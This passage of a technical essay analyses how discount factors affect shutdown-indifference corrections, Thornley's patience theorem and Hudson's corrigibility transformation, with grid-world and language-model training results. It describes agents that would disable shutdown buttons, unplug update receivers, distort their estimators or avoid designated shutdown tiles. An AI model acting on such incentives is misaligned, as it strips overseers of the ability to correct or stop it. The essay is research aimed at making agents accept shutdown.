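Holtman lists three safety benefits of a finite horizon. The agent never begins a plan that pays off only after more than N steps, which makes it easier to oversee. Errors in its reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. People could also exploit its short horizon if they had to fight it. A switch within the next N steps still matters to the agent, so it still needs C, and also D if it can change its estimator.

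Every D is finite because every planning world has a last step, but the corrections may no longer offset what they should. This happens with the opposite-expecting estimator at γ = 1 when the agent looks one step ahead. After a +1, the estimator expects a −1 next. In the agent's planning world, that next step is the last and has a correction of −1, so the present correction is 1 − (−1) = 2. The two corrections add up to the gap of 1, as they should. But the horizon then moves forward, and after a −1 the same calculation gives a correction of −2 instead of the planned −1. The actual corrections therefore add up to 0, leaving the whole gap uncorrected.

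A finite horizon can cause problems with ordinary rewards too. In an example from Hutter, an agent earns nothing until it first takes a certain action, and taking it for the first time in cycle k earns (k−1)/k. With a two-cycle horizon, acting in cycle 2 earns 1/2, while waiting until cycle 3 earns 2/3. In cycle 3, acting earns 2/3, while waiting until cycle 4 earns 3/4. The agent always prefers to wait one more cycle, so it never earns anything.

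Holtman's paper has a more promising design that does not shorten the horizon. People can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal, but the agent plans as if its present function will apply at every future step. It behaves exactly like an earlier Holtman agent that relied on a balancing payment. Because it has no payment to collect, it has no payment-related reason to distort its estimator, so D is unnecessary at any discount factor. But the agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, and Holtman warns that it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal.

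### Settling corrections less often

Suppose the agent can change its estimator only once every m steps, and a correction falls due only then. Each settlement has γᵐ times the weight of the one before. The ratio q in the proof becomes γᵐ/(1−γᵐ), which is below 1 if γᵐ is below one half. The general bound on D is then B(1−γᵐ)/(1−2γᵐ):

| γ | Shortest interval that works | Bound on D at that interval | Bound at twice the interval |
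|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 12B | 1.4B |
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 21B | 1.5B |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | about 1,500B | 1.5B |

Settlements must be far enough apart that more than half of the agent's total discount weight falls before the next one. Hutter uses this halfway point to measure how far ahead an agent looks, and puts it at roughly 10 to 20 cycles for γ = 0.95. Near the threshold, lengthening the interval lowers the bound sharply. At γ = 0.99, going from 69 to 100 steps lowers it from about 1,500B to 2.4B.

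This method works only if the estimator is protected between settlements. Otherwise, in the coin toss, the agent could become sure of heads just after one settlement, receive a C of 1 when its goal changed, and restore its fair-coin estimator before the next. The estimator would then be the same at both settlements, so nothing would be corrected. Logging such swaps and correcting for them all at the next settlement wouldn't help, because each swap would still have its own correction, which would have to offset the corrections for all later swaps. The agent must have fewer opportunities to change its estimator, and making settlements rarer doesn't by itself reduce them.

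The protection need not stop the agent from learning. Updates by Bayes' rule need no correction, so designers would only have to block outright replacement of the estimator. But the block also applies to better estimators. At γ = 0.99, an agent that discovers one a step after a settlement has to wait another 68 steps to adopt it. The scheme also gives the agent no reason to respect the block. In the coin toss, breaking it is worth 1 to the agent, so the agent would give up any reward smaller than 1 to do so.

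### A lower discount factor for corrections alone

A tempting compromise is to let the agent value its rewards at γ = 0.99 while the formula for D discounts later corrections at, say, 0.4. D then can't exceed 3B. (At γ = 0.99, B is 20,000, so even this bound is 60,000.) But the agent still values those later corrections at 0.99 per step, and D no longer offsets all of them:

| When the later correction arrives | Its weight for the agent | Weight that D offsets | Left uncorrected |
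|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 2 steps ahead | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 5 steps ahead | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 10 steps ahead | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| All later steps together | 99 | 0.67 | 98.3 |

No factor below one half does much better, because the weights that D offsets would still add up to less than 1, out of a total of 99. The agent again gains from the detour in the coin-toss example. The later correction of 0.2 is worth 0.198 when the agent gives up its sharper estimator, and D removes only 0.08 of this, leaving a gain of 0.118.

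The designers could instead make the agent itself discount corrections by a factor of 0.4 per step and everything else by 0.99. The formula would then offset all later corrections at the weights the agent actually gives them, but the agent would have two discount rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the danger with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00, always working is worth 3.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three options.

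Pitis proves that this is a general problem. When objectives can have any discount factors, no way of combining them meets every condition on a short list. One condition is that today's ranking of tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's ranking.

Corrections can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose an action earns 0.5 in ordinary reward and incurs a correction of −1. One step beforehand, the agent values the action at 0.495 − 0.4 = 0.095 and plans to take it. When the time comes, it values the action at −0.5 and refuses. Until then, the agent has a reason to commit its future self to the action.

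Pitis restores consistency by letting the agent's rewards depend on its history. For example, an agent could keep the weights it had at the start. Ten steps into a run, a correction would count about one ten-thousandth as much as an ordinary reward of the same size, which is too little to deter anything.

### A random stop

Future rewards count for less when an agent may stop at any step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the standard result that a chance of 1−γ of ending at each step has the same effect on expected reward as discounting by γ. One of their examples of such an ending is someone shutting down a robot. If an agent already discounts by γ and also has a probability p of stopping at each step, its combined discount factor is (1−p)γ.

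That factor falls below one half only if p exceeds 0.444 at γ = 0.9, or 0.495 at γ = 0.99. The agent would then last about two steps on average. D would be bounded, but only because the agent had become as short-sighted as one with γ below one half.

The equivalence also requires that the agent can't influence the stop, and Dewanto and Gallagher caution that it may fail if termination depends on the agent's situation or actions. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.98. If the agent could disable the stop, the same rewards would be worth 100. The method therefore gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, and if the agent succeeded, its discount factor would return to 0.99.

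Holtman avoids that incentive by leaving the stop out of the planning world. One of Holtman's agents halts automatically after a set number of steps but plans as if it will continue, so it has no direct reason to disable the timer. Because it plans this way, its calculation of D also has no last step to work back from, and the timer does not reduce the weight of later corrections.

Another variant would stop only the corrections at a random time and let the agent continue. The agent would keep its foresight, but the corrections would end after about two steps on average, and it could then distort its estimator freely.

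### Long-run average reward

An agent can do without discounting if it maximizes its long-run average reward, also called the gain:

g = the limit, as T grows, of (expected total reward over T steps)/T.

This average ignores whatever happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. A second quantity, the transient value or bias, measures how far the total reward runs ahead of or behind the average in that early period. Dewanto and Gallagher connect both to discounted value:

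discounted value = g/(1−γ) + bias + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

If the warehouse robot stands idle for ten steps and then sorts parcels forever for a reward of 0.8 per step, its average reward g is 0.8 and its bias is −8. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms, g/(1−γ) and the bias, give 80 − 8 = 72, while the exact discounted value is 72.35. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses this relation to define the optimal bias as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the best discounted value minus the best g/(1−γ).

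Under average reward, no single payment can make up for a permanent switch from sorting to sweeping. A C of 5 adds 0.5 per step over ten steps, 0.005 over a thousand and nothing in the limit. By its old standard, the robot loses 0.5 at every step after the switch, or 500 after a thousand steps and 5,000 after ten thousand.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) studies problems of this kind, in which an irreversible move can commit an agent to a worse long-run average. One of its examples is a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again. If the operators later reversed the switch for good, the average would be unaffected and the robot would need no compensation.

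For a permanent switch, compensation has to be added at every step. The robot needs an extra 0.5 for each step it spends sweeping, which raises its average from 0.3 to 0.8. Shutdown also needs compensation at every step, so the robot's reward account would have to grow by 0.8 per step after it had been turned off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that policies with the best average reward tend to avoid a terminal state such as shutdown, so using average reward does not by itself make an agent indifferent to its off-switch.

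With streams, the robot can again gain by changing its estimator. An estimator that puts sorting at 0.9 and sweeping at 0.2 would set the stream at 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the robot would gain 0.2 per step forever by adopting it. To cancel this gain, D must also be a stream, here of −0.2 per step. If each change of estimator adds another stream to those already running, the average counts all of them in full, however late they start. Corrections then follow the same recursion as in the undiscounted case. With k later changes, a correction can reach 2ᵏ times the largest gap, and with an unlimited number of changes there is no general bound.

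The second test is also a problem, because the robot is indifferent only in terms of average reward. It could spend a thousand steps obstructing its operators and sorting no parcels without changing its average, so it has no reason either to manipulate them or to refrain. If a small error made the stream 0.499 instead of 0.5, the robot would accept any finite loss to prevent the switch, because a permanent loss of 0.001 per step outweighs any finite loss in the long-run average. A discounting agent would weigh the two losses against each other, and at γ = 0.99 the same error amounts to a total discounted loss of only 0.1.

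An agent that is indifferent to when it receives reward may also never act. Hutter, who sums up the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy", gives an example in which the reward for acting grows with each cycle of delay. An agent with a finite lifetime waits until its last cycle to act. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the wait, and an agent that follows the limiting policy never acts.

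The transient value can break these ties. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives an environment where every policy has an average reward of −1 but the transient values differ, which identifies the best policy. (Discounting also finds it if γ is above about 0.909.) For the robot, a thousand steps of obstruction would lower the transient value by 800, which is a good reason to avoid it. But any one-off C or D, which doesn't affect the average, also counts in the transient value, and it counts in full whenever it arrives.

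One can also keep discounting and multiply every value by 1−γ. Hutter defines discounted value this way. If rewards are between 0 and 1, so is the value, and it approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. If designers scaled all rewards and payments by 1−γ, the bound on D would fall from 2/[(1−γ)(1−2γ)] to 2/(1−2γ). At γ = 0.49, the bound would fall from 196 to 100. The threshold would stay at one half, because the present correction and the later ones would shrink by the same factor.

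## What strong discounting costs in long-range planning

If none of these substitutes works, a designer can use a discount factor below one half, which keeps the corrections bounded even if successive estimators disagree completely. But an agent with that discount factor prefers a single reward of 1 now to a reward of 1 at every later step forever. The later rewards are worth γ/(1−γ) in total, the ratio q from the proof, which is less than 1 when γ is below one half. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 99.

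### A choice between 1 now and 32 later

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 32. Its choice depends on γ:

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward ten steps away | Present value of the 32 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 steps | 0.01% | 0.003 | 1 now |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1 now |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 11.2 | 32 later |
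| 0.95 | 20 steps | 60% | 19.2 | 32 later |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 28.9 | 32 later |

An agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 32. It waits only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.71. At γ = 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value, so a reward ten steps away would have to exceed 1,024 for the agent to wait. This agent would wait for the 32 only if it were at most four steps away, where its discounted value is 2.

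Strong discounting also rules out plans that require small losses before a large reward. Suppose the 32 is the only reward available, but the agent loses 0.1 at each of the ten steps before it. At γ = 0.5, the discounted losses total 0.20 and the discounted reward is 0.03, so the agent gives up a gain of 32 to avoid losing a total of 1. At γ = 0.95, the discounted losses total 0.80 and the discounted reward is 19.2, so it accepts the plan.

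Even the agent with γ = 0.5 would collect the reward of 32 if it had to give up nothing to get it. In practice, its estimates would have to be very accurate, because an error of 0.05 in the value of a nearby reward would outweigh the discounted value of the 32. At this discount factor, a reward of 1 that is 24 or more steps away is lost to rounding when added to a reward of 1 now in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

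### How long a step lasts

A discount factor applies per step, so its effect in real time depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.5, the effective horizon is two seconds for an agent that acts once a second and two days for an agent that acts once a day. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) makes this conversion for trading. A portfolio manager who rebalances daily at γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 trading days, and one who rebalances weekly at γ = 0.95 has a horizon of 20 weeks, which is also 100 trading days.

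Systems that act many times a second have therefore needed very high discount factors. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, made about 7.5 decisions per second. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward's weight halved with about every five minutes of delay instead of every 46 seconds. At γ = 0.5, it would have halved with every decision, or every 0.13 seconds. DeepMind's Agent57, which in 2020 became the first system to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, chose among several discount factors close to 1 as it trained.

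Designers could reduce the effect of the one-half limit by making each step longer. As with less frequent settlements, this helps only if the agent can't replace its estimator during a step. Longer steps also make the agent slower to react. A warehouse robot that committed to each action for a whole day would have a two-day horizon but could not stop for a fallen parcel.

### Patience and the shutdown button

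Patience makes an agent more useful but also more willing to make sacrifices to control its own off-switch. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a version of this trade-off without assuming any particular form of discounting. He describes each possible run by the agent's utility at each step, which measures how far it achieves its goals at that step. For example, in the run ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent gets a utility of 6, then 2, and then the shutdown button is pressed.

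Thornley defines a perfectly patient agent as one that does not care about the order in which utilities arrive, and a minimally patient agent as one that, in at least one case, accepts less utility at an earlier step to get more at a later one. He expects agents without even minimal patience to be of little use. Because each action starts a new step, they would look to us as if they were "flailing wildly".

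To state the theorem, take an ordinary run ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i and j are the utilities at an earlier and a later step, and a, b and c stand for everything before, between and after them. The agent is patient in this case if, for some positive amounts e, k and l,

- it prefers ⟨a, i−e, b, j+ke, c⟩ to the ordinary run, so it would give up e early to gain ke later;
- it prefers the ordinary run to ⟨a, i+e, b, j−le, c⟩, so it would refuse an extra e early if this cost it le later.

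Now compare the ordinary run with ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, in which people press the button just before the later step. The proof goes through the possible preferences between these two:

1. If the agent prefers the ordinary run, it likes the run with the early sacrifice even better. It therefore prefers that run to shutdown, and will give up e early to prevent the press and collect the larger later utility.
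2. If the agent prefers shutdown, it likes the run with the extra e even less than the ordinary one. It will therefore forgo that extra e to bring about the press.
3. If the agent is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

If an agent is more patient, smaller values of k and l are enough, so it will give up a larger e for the same later gain. If the agent discounts by γ per step and the two utilities are n steps apart, k and l must both exceed 1/γⁿ. Over ten steps, this threshold is 1,024 at γ = 0.5 and 1.67 at γ = 0.95. For a later gain ke of 32, the agent will give up almost 0.03 at γ = 0.5 and almost 19.2 at γ = 0.95, the same figures as in the choice between 1 and 32.

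Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. He suggests that, to meet a low standard of usefulness, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. It will then also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step, if that lets it find 101. With exponential discounting, an agent makes this choice only if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495, so an agent with γ = 0.4 would take the 50 facts. The range between this threshold and Armstrong's limit is very narrow, and at γ = 0.495 the general bound on D is already about 400.

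Strong discounting does have a benefit here, because it reduces how much reward an agent would give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the warehouse robot, which earns 0.8 per step, has no compensatory reward and expects a shutdown at the next step. It would give up at most 7.2 to prevent the shutdown at γ = 0.9, and at most 0.8 at γ = 0.5. For a shutdown ten steps away, the limits are 2.8 and 0.0016. A robot with γ = 0.5 would therefore make almost no long-term preparations against being turned off, though it would still disable the button at the last moment if doing so meant giving up less than 0.8.

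### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the agent prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- **Pareto Indifference:** it is indifferent between runs that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

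Thornley says that Armstrong's correcting term, C, violates Option Set Independence because it varies to keep the agent indifferent. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent that receives C, but describes the incentive that patience creates in an agent that does not receive it.

Thornley hopes to give up Completeness. An agent could then lack any preference between a short run and a long one without being exactly indifferent, so a small improvement to either run would not make the agent prefer it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a training method based on this idea by Cullen and colleagues. In small grid worlds, their agents learned to choose the length of a run at random and to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had.

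This approach also has a drawback. Thorstad gives an example in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The trained agent randomizes between the two lengths no matter how many more coins the longer run offers. An agent that discounts strongly could at least prefer the longer run when the extra coins came soon enough.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem, which concerns whether an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, leaves out what the agent learns from a request to shut down. Such a request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that respects human preferences may also care whether it has ignored one. The patience theorem does not use the assumption Thorstad criticizes, but a similar objection applies to Pareto Indifference. Two runs could have the same utilities and shutdown time even though the agent defied a request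 in only one. If its utilities did not already count the defiance, the agent could reasonably prefer the run in which it did not defy a request.

The evidence in a request fits into the theorem more easily. If the agent concludes from this evidence that shutdown is better, it falls under the second case of the proof and will give something up to cause the shutdown. Thorstad does not consider that a fault when the alternative is a catastrophe.

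A 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad also examines, depends on γ. They start with a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, shutdown is no longer best. They conclude that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in such situations, assuming training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad rejects that assumption because current systems apply much of what they learn to unfamiliar cases. His objection doesn't change the role of γ, but it weakens the case that a patient agent will usually end up with a goal that conflicts with shutdown.

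### When a shorter horizon helps

Strong discounting does less harm when an agent has a poor model of its world. Suppose instead that the model is exact, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designers judge the agent at a discount factor of 0.99, but it plans with a lower factor γ. It can lose at most 100 − 1/(1−γ), which is 80 at γ = 0.95 and 98 at γ = 0.5. For example, an agent with γ just below 0.5 will take a single reward of 1 now over an endless stream of such rewards starting at the next step. The stream is worth 99 to the designers, so the agent loses 98, which is almost the maximum for that γ.

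An inaccurate model adds a second source of loss, because errors build up over long plans. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent with an inaccurate model may do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designers use to judge it. *POMRL* (2022) builds on their bound, which describes the tradeoff between the loss from a short horizon and the loss from an inaccurate model. In its simulations, more data reduced the total loss and raised the best discount factor for planning.

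Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same tension in agents that planned with learned models, which performed best at intermediate values of γ. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the benefit of lower discount factors when data are limited, and noted that they do harm in other settings.

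An agent that needs D has an imperfect estimator, so it may lose less by ignoring distant rewards than an ideal planner would. But this loss grows as its estimator improves.

### Experiments with discount factors from 0.9 to 1

None of the experiments below uses double indifference, so they can't directly measure the performance lost by keeping corrections bounded. The clearest comparisons also go no lower than γ = 0.9, far above the limit of one half. They show how performance changes as the horizon shrinks, and the loss below one half is an inference from that trend and from the arithmetic.

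*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests whether discounting makes an agent undervalue information. It compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also counts the information its actions will provide. Both agents ran at discount factors of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 in three environments with hidden facts.

In the simplest environment, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. The other two environments, a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown rewards), required several observations before the agent could tell the possibilities apart. At γ = 0.9, the agents behaved identically, making about six observations in the diagnosis task and two in the bandit task. The effective horizon of ten steps at this discount factor was already too short for a series of observations to be worthwhile.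 At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the bandit task, as it was without discounting.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of three sizes on longer tasks, which can take dozens of operations. The tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out requests, such as moving one alarm and disabling the others, across several applications. After each turn, ProCredit reruns the checks that define success and rewards the model for any increase in the fraction that pass. The model receives a further reward for completing the whole task.

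When Ma and colleagues discounted the return from each turn, the models took fewer turns but failed more of the hard tasks. Undiscounted training did better at all three sizes. They also compared ProCredit with GiGPO, which used the same progress rewards with its usual discount factor of 0.95, and with GRPO, which gives every turn equal credit for the final outcome. These are the percentages of tasks completed on the standard test, averaged over three training runs:

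| Model size | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.5 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 | 57.0 | 75.0 |

Ma and colleagues attribute GiGPO's poor results to its discount factor. But the methods also assign credit differently, so the table alone can't separate the two causes. Ma and colleagues also tested ProCredit with and without discounting, which is better evidence of discounting's effect.

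Discounting would favor short attempts. If a model is rewarded only when it succeeds, ten extra turns are worthwhile at γ = 0.95 only if they make success at least 1.67 times as likely. At γ = 0.5, success would have to become at least 1,024 times as likely, which is impossible if the quick attempt succeeds even 0.1% of the time.

### Discounting by token and by turn

Most training of language models avoids this problem by not discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. This works because every response ends, which keeps the total reward finite. *EPO* (2025) likewise trains agents without discounting on two text-based benchmarks, ALFWorld and SciWorld, and rewards only the final outcome. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning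 in LLMs* (2025) reports that researchers usually set γ near 1 when they use PPO, a common training algorithm.

Without discounting, a model has no direct incentive to be brief. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens then counts as much as one of 300. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer a mathematics problem. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, but did not discount the reward for correct formatting. Some of their results were:

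| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 21% to 37% shorter in these four cases, with little loss of accuracy. The large gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems. Ayoub and colleagues selected the discount factor that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training, so the similar accuracies partly reflect that choice. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

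Their theory explains both effects. They prove that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximizes the chance of success and then, among equally successful policies, takes the shortest route. With stronger discounting, a quick guess can score higher than a slower, reliable method. At γ = 0.5, a certain success one step later is worth the same as a 50% chance of success now.

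If rewards are discounted per token, a correct answer that takes 170 reasoning tokens keeps half its reward only if γ is about 0.996. At γ = 0.5, it would keep less than one part in 10⁵¹, so capping γ at 0.5 would rule out almost any reasoning when the agent could guess immediately instead.

A turn is a much longer step, since it can contain a whole response or a tool call. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With lower discount factors, the model took fewer turns and came close to matching binary search, which needs about 5.6 turns. They add that when GRPO treats an entire interaction as one action, it fixes the discount factor γ at 1 and removes this incentive to finish quickly. Discounting helped in this game because the fastest strategy is also a reliable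 one.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) also discounts by turn, in mathematics tasks with at most three turns. Its method averaged 51.3 across five tests, compared with 49.8 for GRPO. The method also changed how the model earned partial credit, so discounting may not account for the whole gain.

The length of the task makes a large difference to what a limit of one half per turn would cost. For comparison with AppWorld's dozens of operations, some of GEM's environments run for more than 100 turns. The table shows how much weight a reward on the last turn has at the start:

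| Length of task | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 25% | 90% | 98% |
| 30 turns | 0.0000002% | 23% | 75% |
| 100 turns | about 10⁻²⁸% | 0.6% | 37% |

An agent with γ just below one half could therefore still plan sensibly over three turns. Over 30 turns, it would give up the final reward for almost any gain on the first turn, unless it also received rewards for progress along the way.

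These training results are only indirect evidence about an agent that plans with a low discount factor. The discount factor used in training determines which behavior is reinforced, but the trained model may not discount future rewards the same way. A model can also learn to act well over long periods from single-step rewards, if those rewards already include an estimate of long-run consequences.

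## Training experiments with one-step rewards built from long-run estimates

An agent with γ = 0 ignores all later rewards, but it can still plan far ahead if its reward for each action includes an estimate of what will follow. Two recent training methods use such rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Rubi Hudson, October 2025, revised 2026) uses the agent's own forecast as the estimate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the estimate from an overseer, which may be a person or another model.

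### A long-run value paid one step at a time

Hudson starts with an ordinary goal, made up of a reward function and a discount factor such as 0.95. The designers then give the agent a free way to refuse updates, meaning shutdowns or changes of goal sent through designated channels. Each action now has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it will accept an update that arrives while it is doing it. The transformed goal has γ = 0 and pays

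reward = Q(action, update refused) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

Q is the action's value under the original goal if the agent acts as well as it can afterward. Q is calculated as if the agent refused, even when it accepts, so accepting and refusing tie. The bonus δ breaks the tie in favor of accepting.

Such an agent can wait for a distant reward. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 32 in ten steps, with an original discount factor of 0.95, Q is 1 for taking the small reward and 19.2 for waiting. Waiting therefore gives the larger one-step reward, which is all the agent considers.

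To see how the transformation affects updates, suppose the warehouse robot rates its future by sorting alone, with γ = 0.9, and a signal to start sweeping is about to arrive. The robot can keep sorting or unplug the receiver, which would leave it with a value of 7.5 instead of 8. Let δ be 1.

| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | One-step reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
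| Sorts and refuses the update | 8 | 8 |
| Sorts and accepts it | 0.8 | 9 |
| Unplugs the receiver, would refuse | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Unplugs the receiver, would accept | 7.5 | 8.5 |

The robot sorts in both cases, but it refuses the signal under the original goal and accepts it after the transformation. Unplugging the receiver loses 0.5 and protects the robot only from a signal it could have refused without any loss, so unplugging is never worthwhile.

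Without the option to refuse, the robot would unplug even with γ = 0, because a one-step reward equal to the ordinary long-run value would be 0.8 for sorting and 7.5 for unplugging.

The robot receives the bonus δ whenever it is willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives. It therefore can't earn more by provoking its operators, as it could with a flat bonus for being switched.

### The main theorem and its conditions

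Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making designated updates ineffective in any set of situations would leave the agent's best actions unchanged. The transformed goal meets this definition because Q is already calculated as if the agent refuses every update. Making updates ineffective changes none of the rewards, so it can't change which action is best.

The second half of the theorem shows that, until the first update signal arrives, the transformed agent earns the same discounted reward as an agent with the original goal and takes the same actions, except that it is willing to accept updates. It could do better than an agent that can't refuse updates without giving up reward, because it gives up no reward to protect itself from them.

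The theorem requires that the original goal place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also requires the world to respond the same way to both versions of the agent. People might cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction, which would favor the transformed goal.

A more practical condition is that interfering with the update channel must lower the agent's reward. If unplugging the receiver didn't lower its reward, the robot would get 9 either way and might unplug it. If the robot could also reuse the parts, as in Carey's objection to indifference, and unplugging were worth 8.1, its reward would be 9.1 and it would unplug the receiver. Its goal would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, because it would be unplugging the receiver to get the parts and not to avoid an update, but the operators would have lost their channel.

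In the revised version, Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal serves the original goal better when updates leave the agent's goal in place. Another result is that, under a further condition, an agent can be neutral about people overriding it in the middle of an action only if its reward doesn't depend on the actual consequences of its actions. The transformed reward has this property because it depends on a forecast.

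### Paying before the action takes effect

Because the reward depends only on a forecast, designers can give it after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. Any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs then comes too late to affect that reward. The change could affect the next reward, but the agent gives that one no weight.

In the coin toss, an agent with the compensatory reward C gained 1 by becoming certain of heads, because its new estimator set the payment. A transformed agent with the goal u is paid according to its present estimator, which values u at 0.5 whatever the agent later believes. With the small side bet included, the present estimator gives these values:

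| Estimator adopted | One-step reward, leaving out δ |
|---|---|
| Fair coin (no change) | 0.60 |
| Sure of heads | 0.50 |
| Sharper, biased toward tails | 0.68 |

These are the same totals that C and D produced together. The agent rejects the distorted estimator and adopts the more accurate one without a second-order correction, but it does need to forecast how its later beliefs will affect its later bets.

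Hudson proves a similar result for goals. Even if training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value the rewards themselves, it has no reason to give itself an easier goal, because the reward for that action is already fixed.

Q contains only the original rewards, so a payment does not depend on later payments and does not have to offset them. Q obeys an ordinary Bellman equation, so it is bounded for every discount factor below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an original γ of 0.95, no payment can exceed 20 + δ.

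Armstrong's formula gives the same answer for an agent with γ = 0. In the formula, b is the gap between two sums of compensatory rewards that can differ only in their later terms. Those terms have zero weight when γ = 0, so b is zero and so is D. The one-half limit applies to the discount factor an agent uses to weigh its rewards. In Hudson's design this factor is 0, while the discount factor for planning is a separate number in the forecast.

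### Tests in grid worlds

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks that moved around a grid. In the first experiment, the agent received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square, discounted at γ = 0.95. To get there, it had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile was a designated channel, whose signal the agent could refuse. The other represented an improper shutdown. Each tile had a button that disabled it, and the agent was meant to disable only the improper one.

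Hudson compared five versions, training each from 64 random starting points (seeds). The transformed agents received a δ of 8. Two other versions received a bonus of 2 or 128 for actually shutting down at the designated tile, one could not refuse shutdown, and one had no modification. The results, in percent of runs, were:

| Version | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, improper tile already disabled | Reached the goal, designated tile already disabled |
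|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1 | 92.2 | 100 |
| Bonus of 128 for shutdown | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 |
| Bonus of 2 for shutdown | 6.3 | 7.8 | 96.9 |
| No modification | 6.3 | 7.8 | 98.4 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 | 1.6 | 62.5 |

The designated tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, so acceptance rates of 89% and 92% are about as high as possible. With both tiles active, every transformed agent either accepted a designated shutdown or reached the goal, so the improper tile stopped none of them. The agents that could not refuse shutdown avoided it instead by disabling the designated tile, in 63% of runs with both tiles active and in 80% with the improper tile already off.

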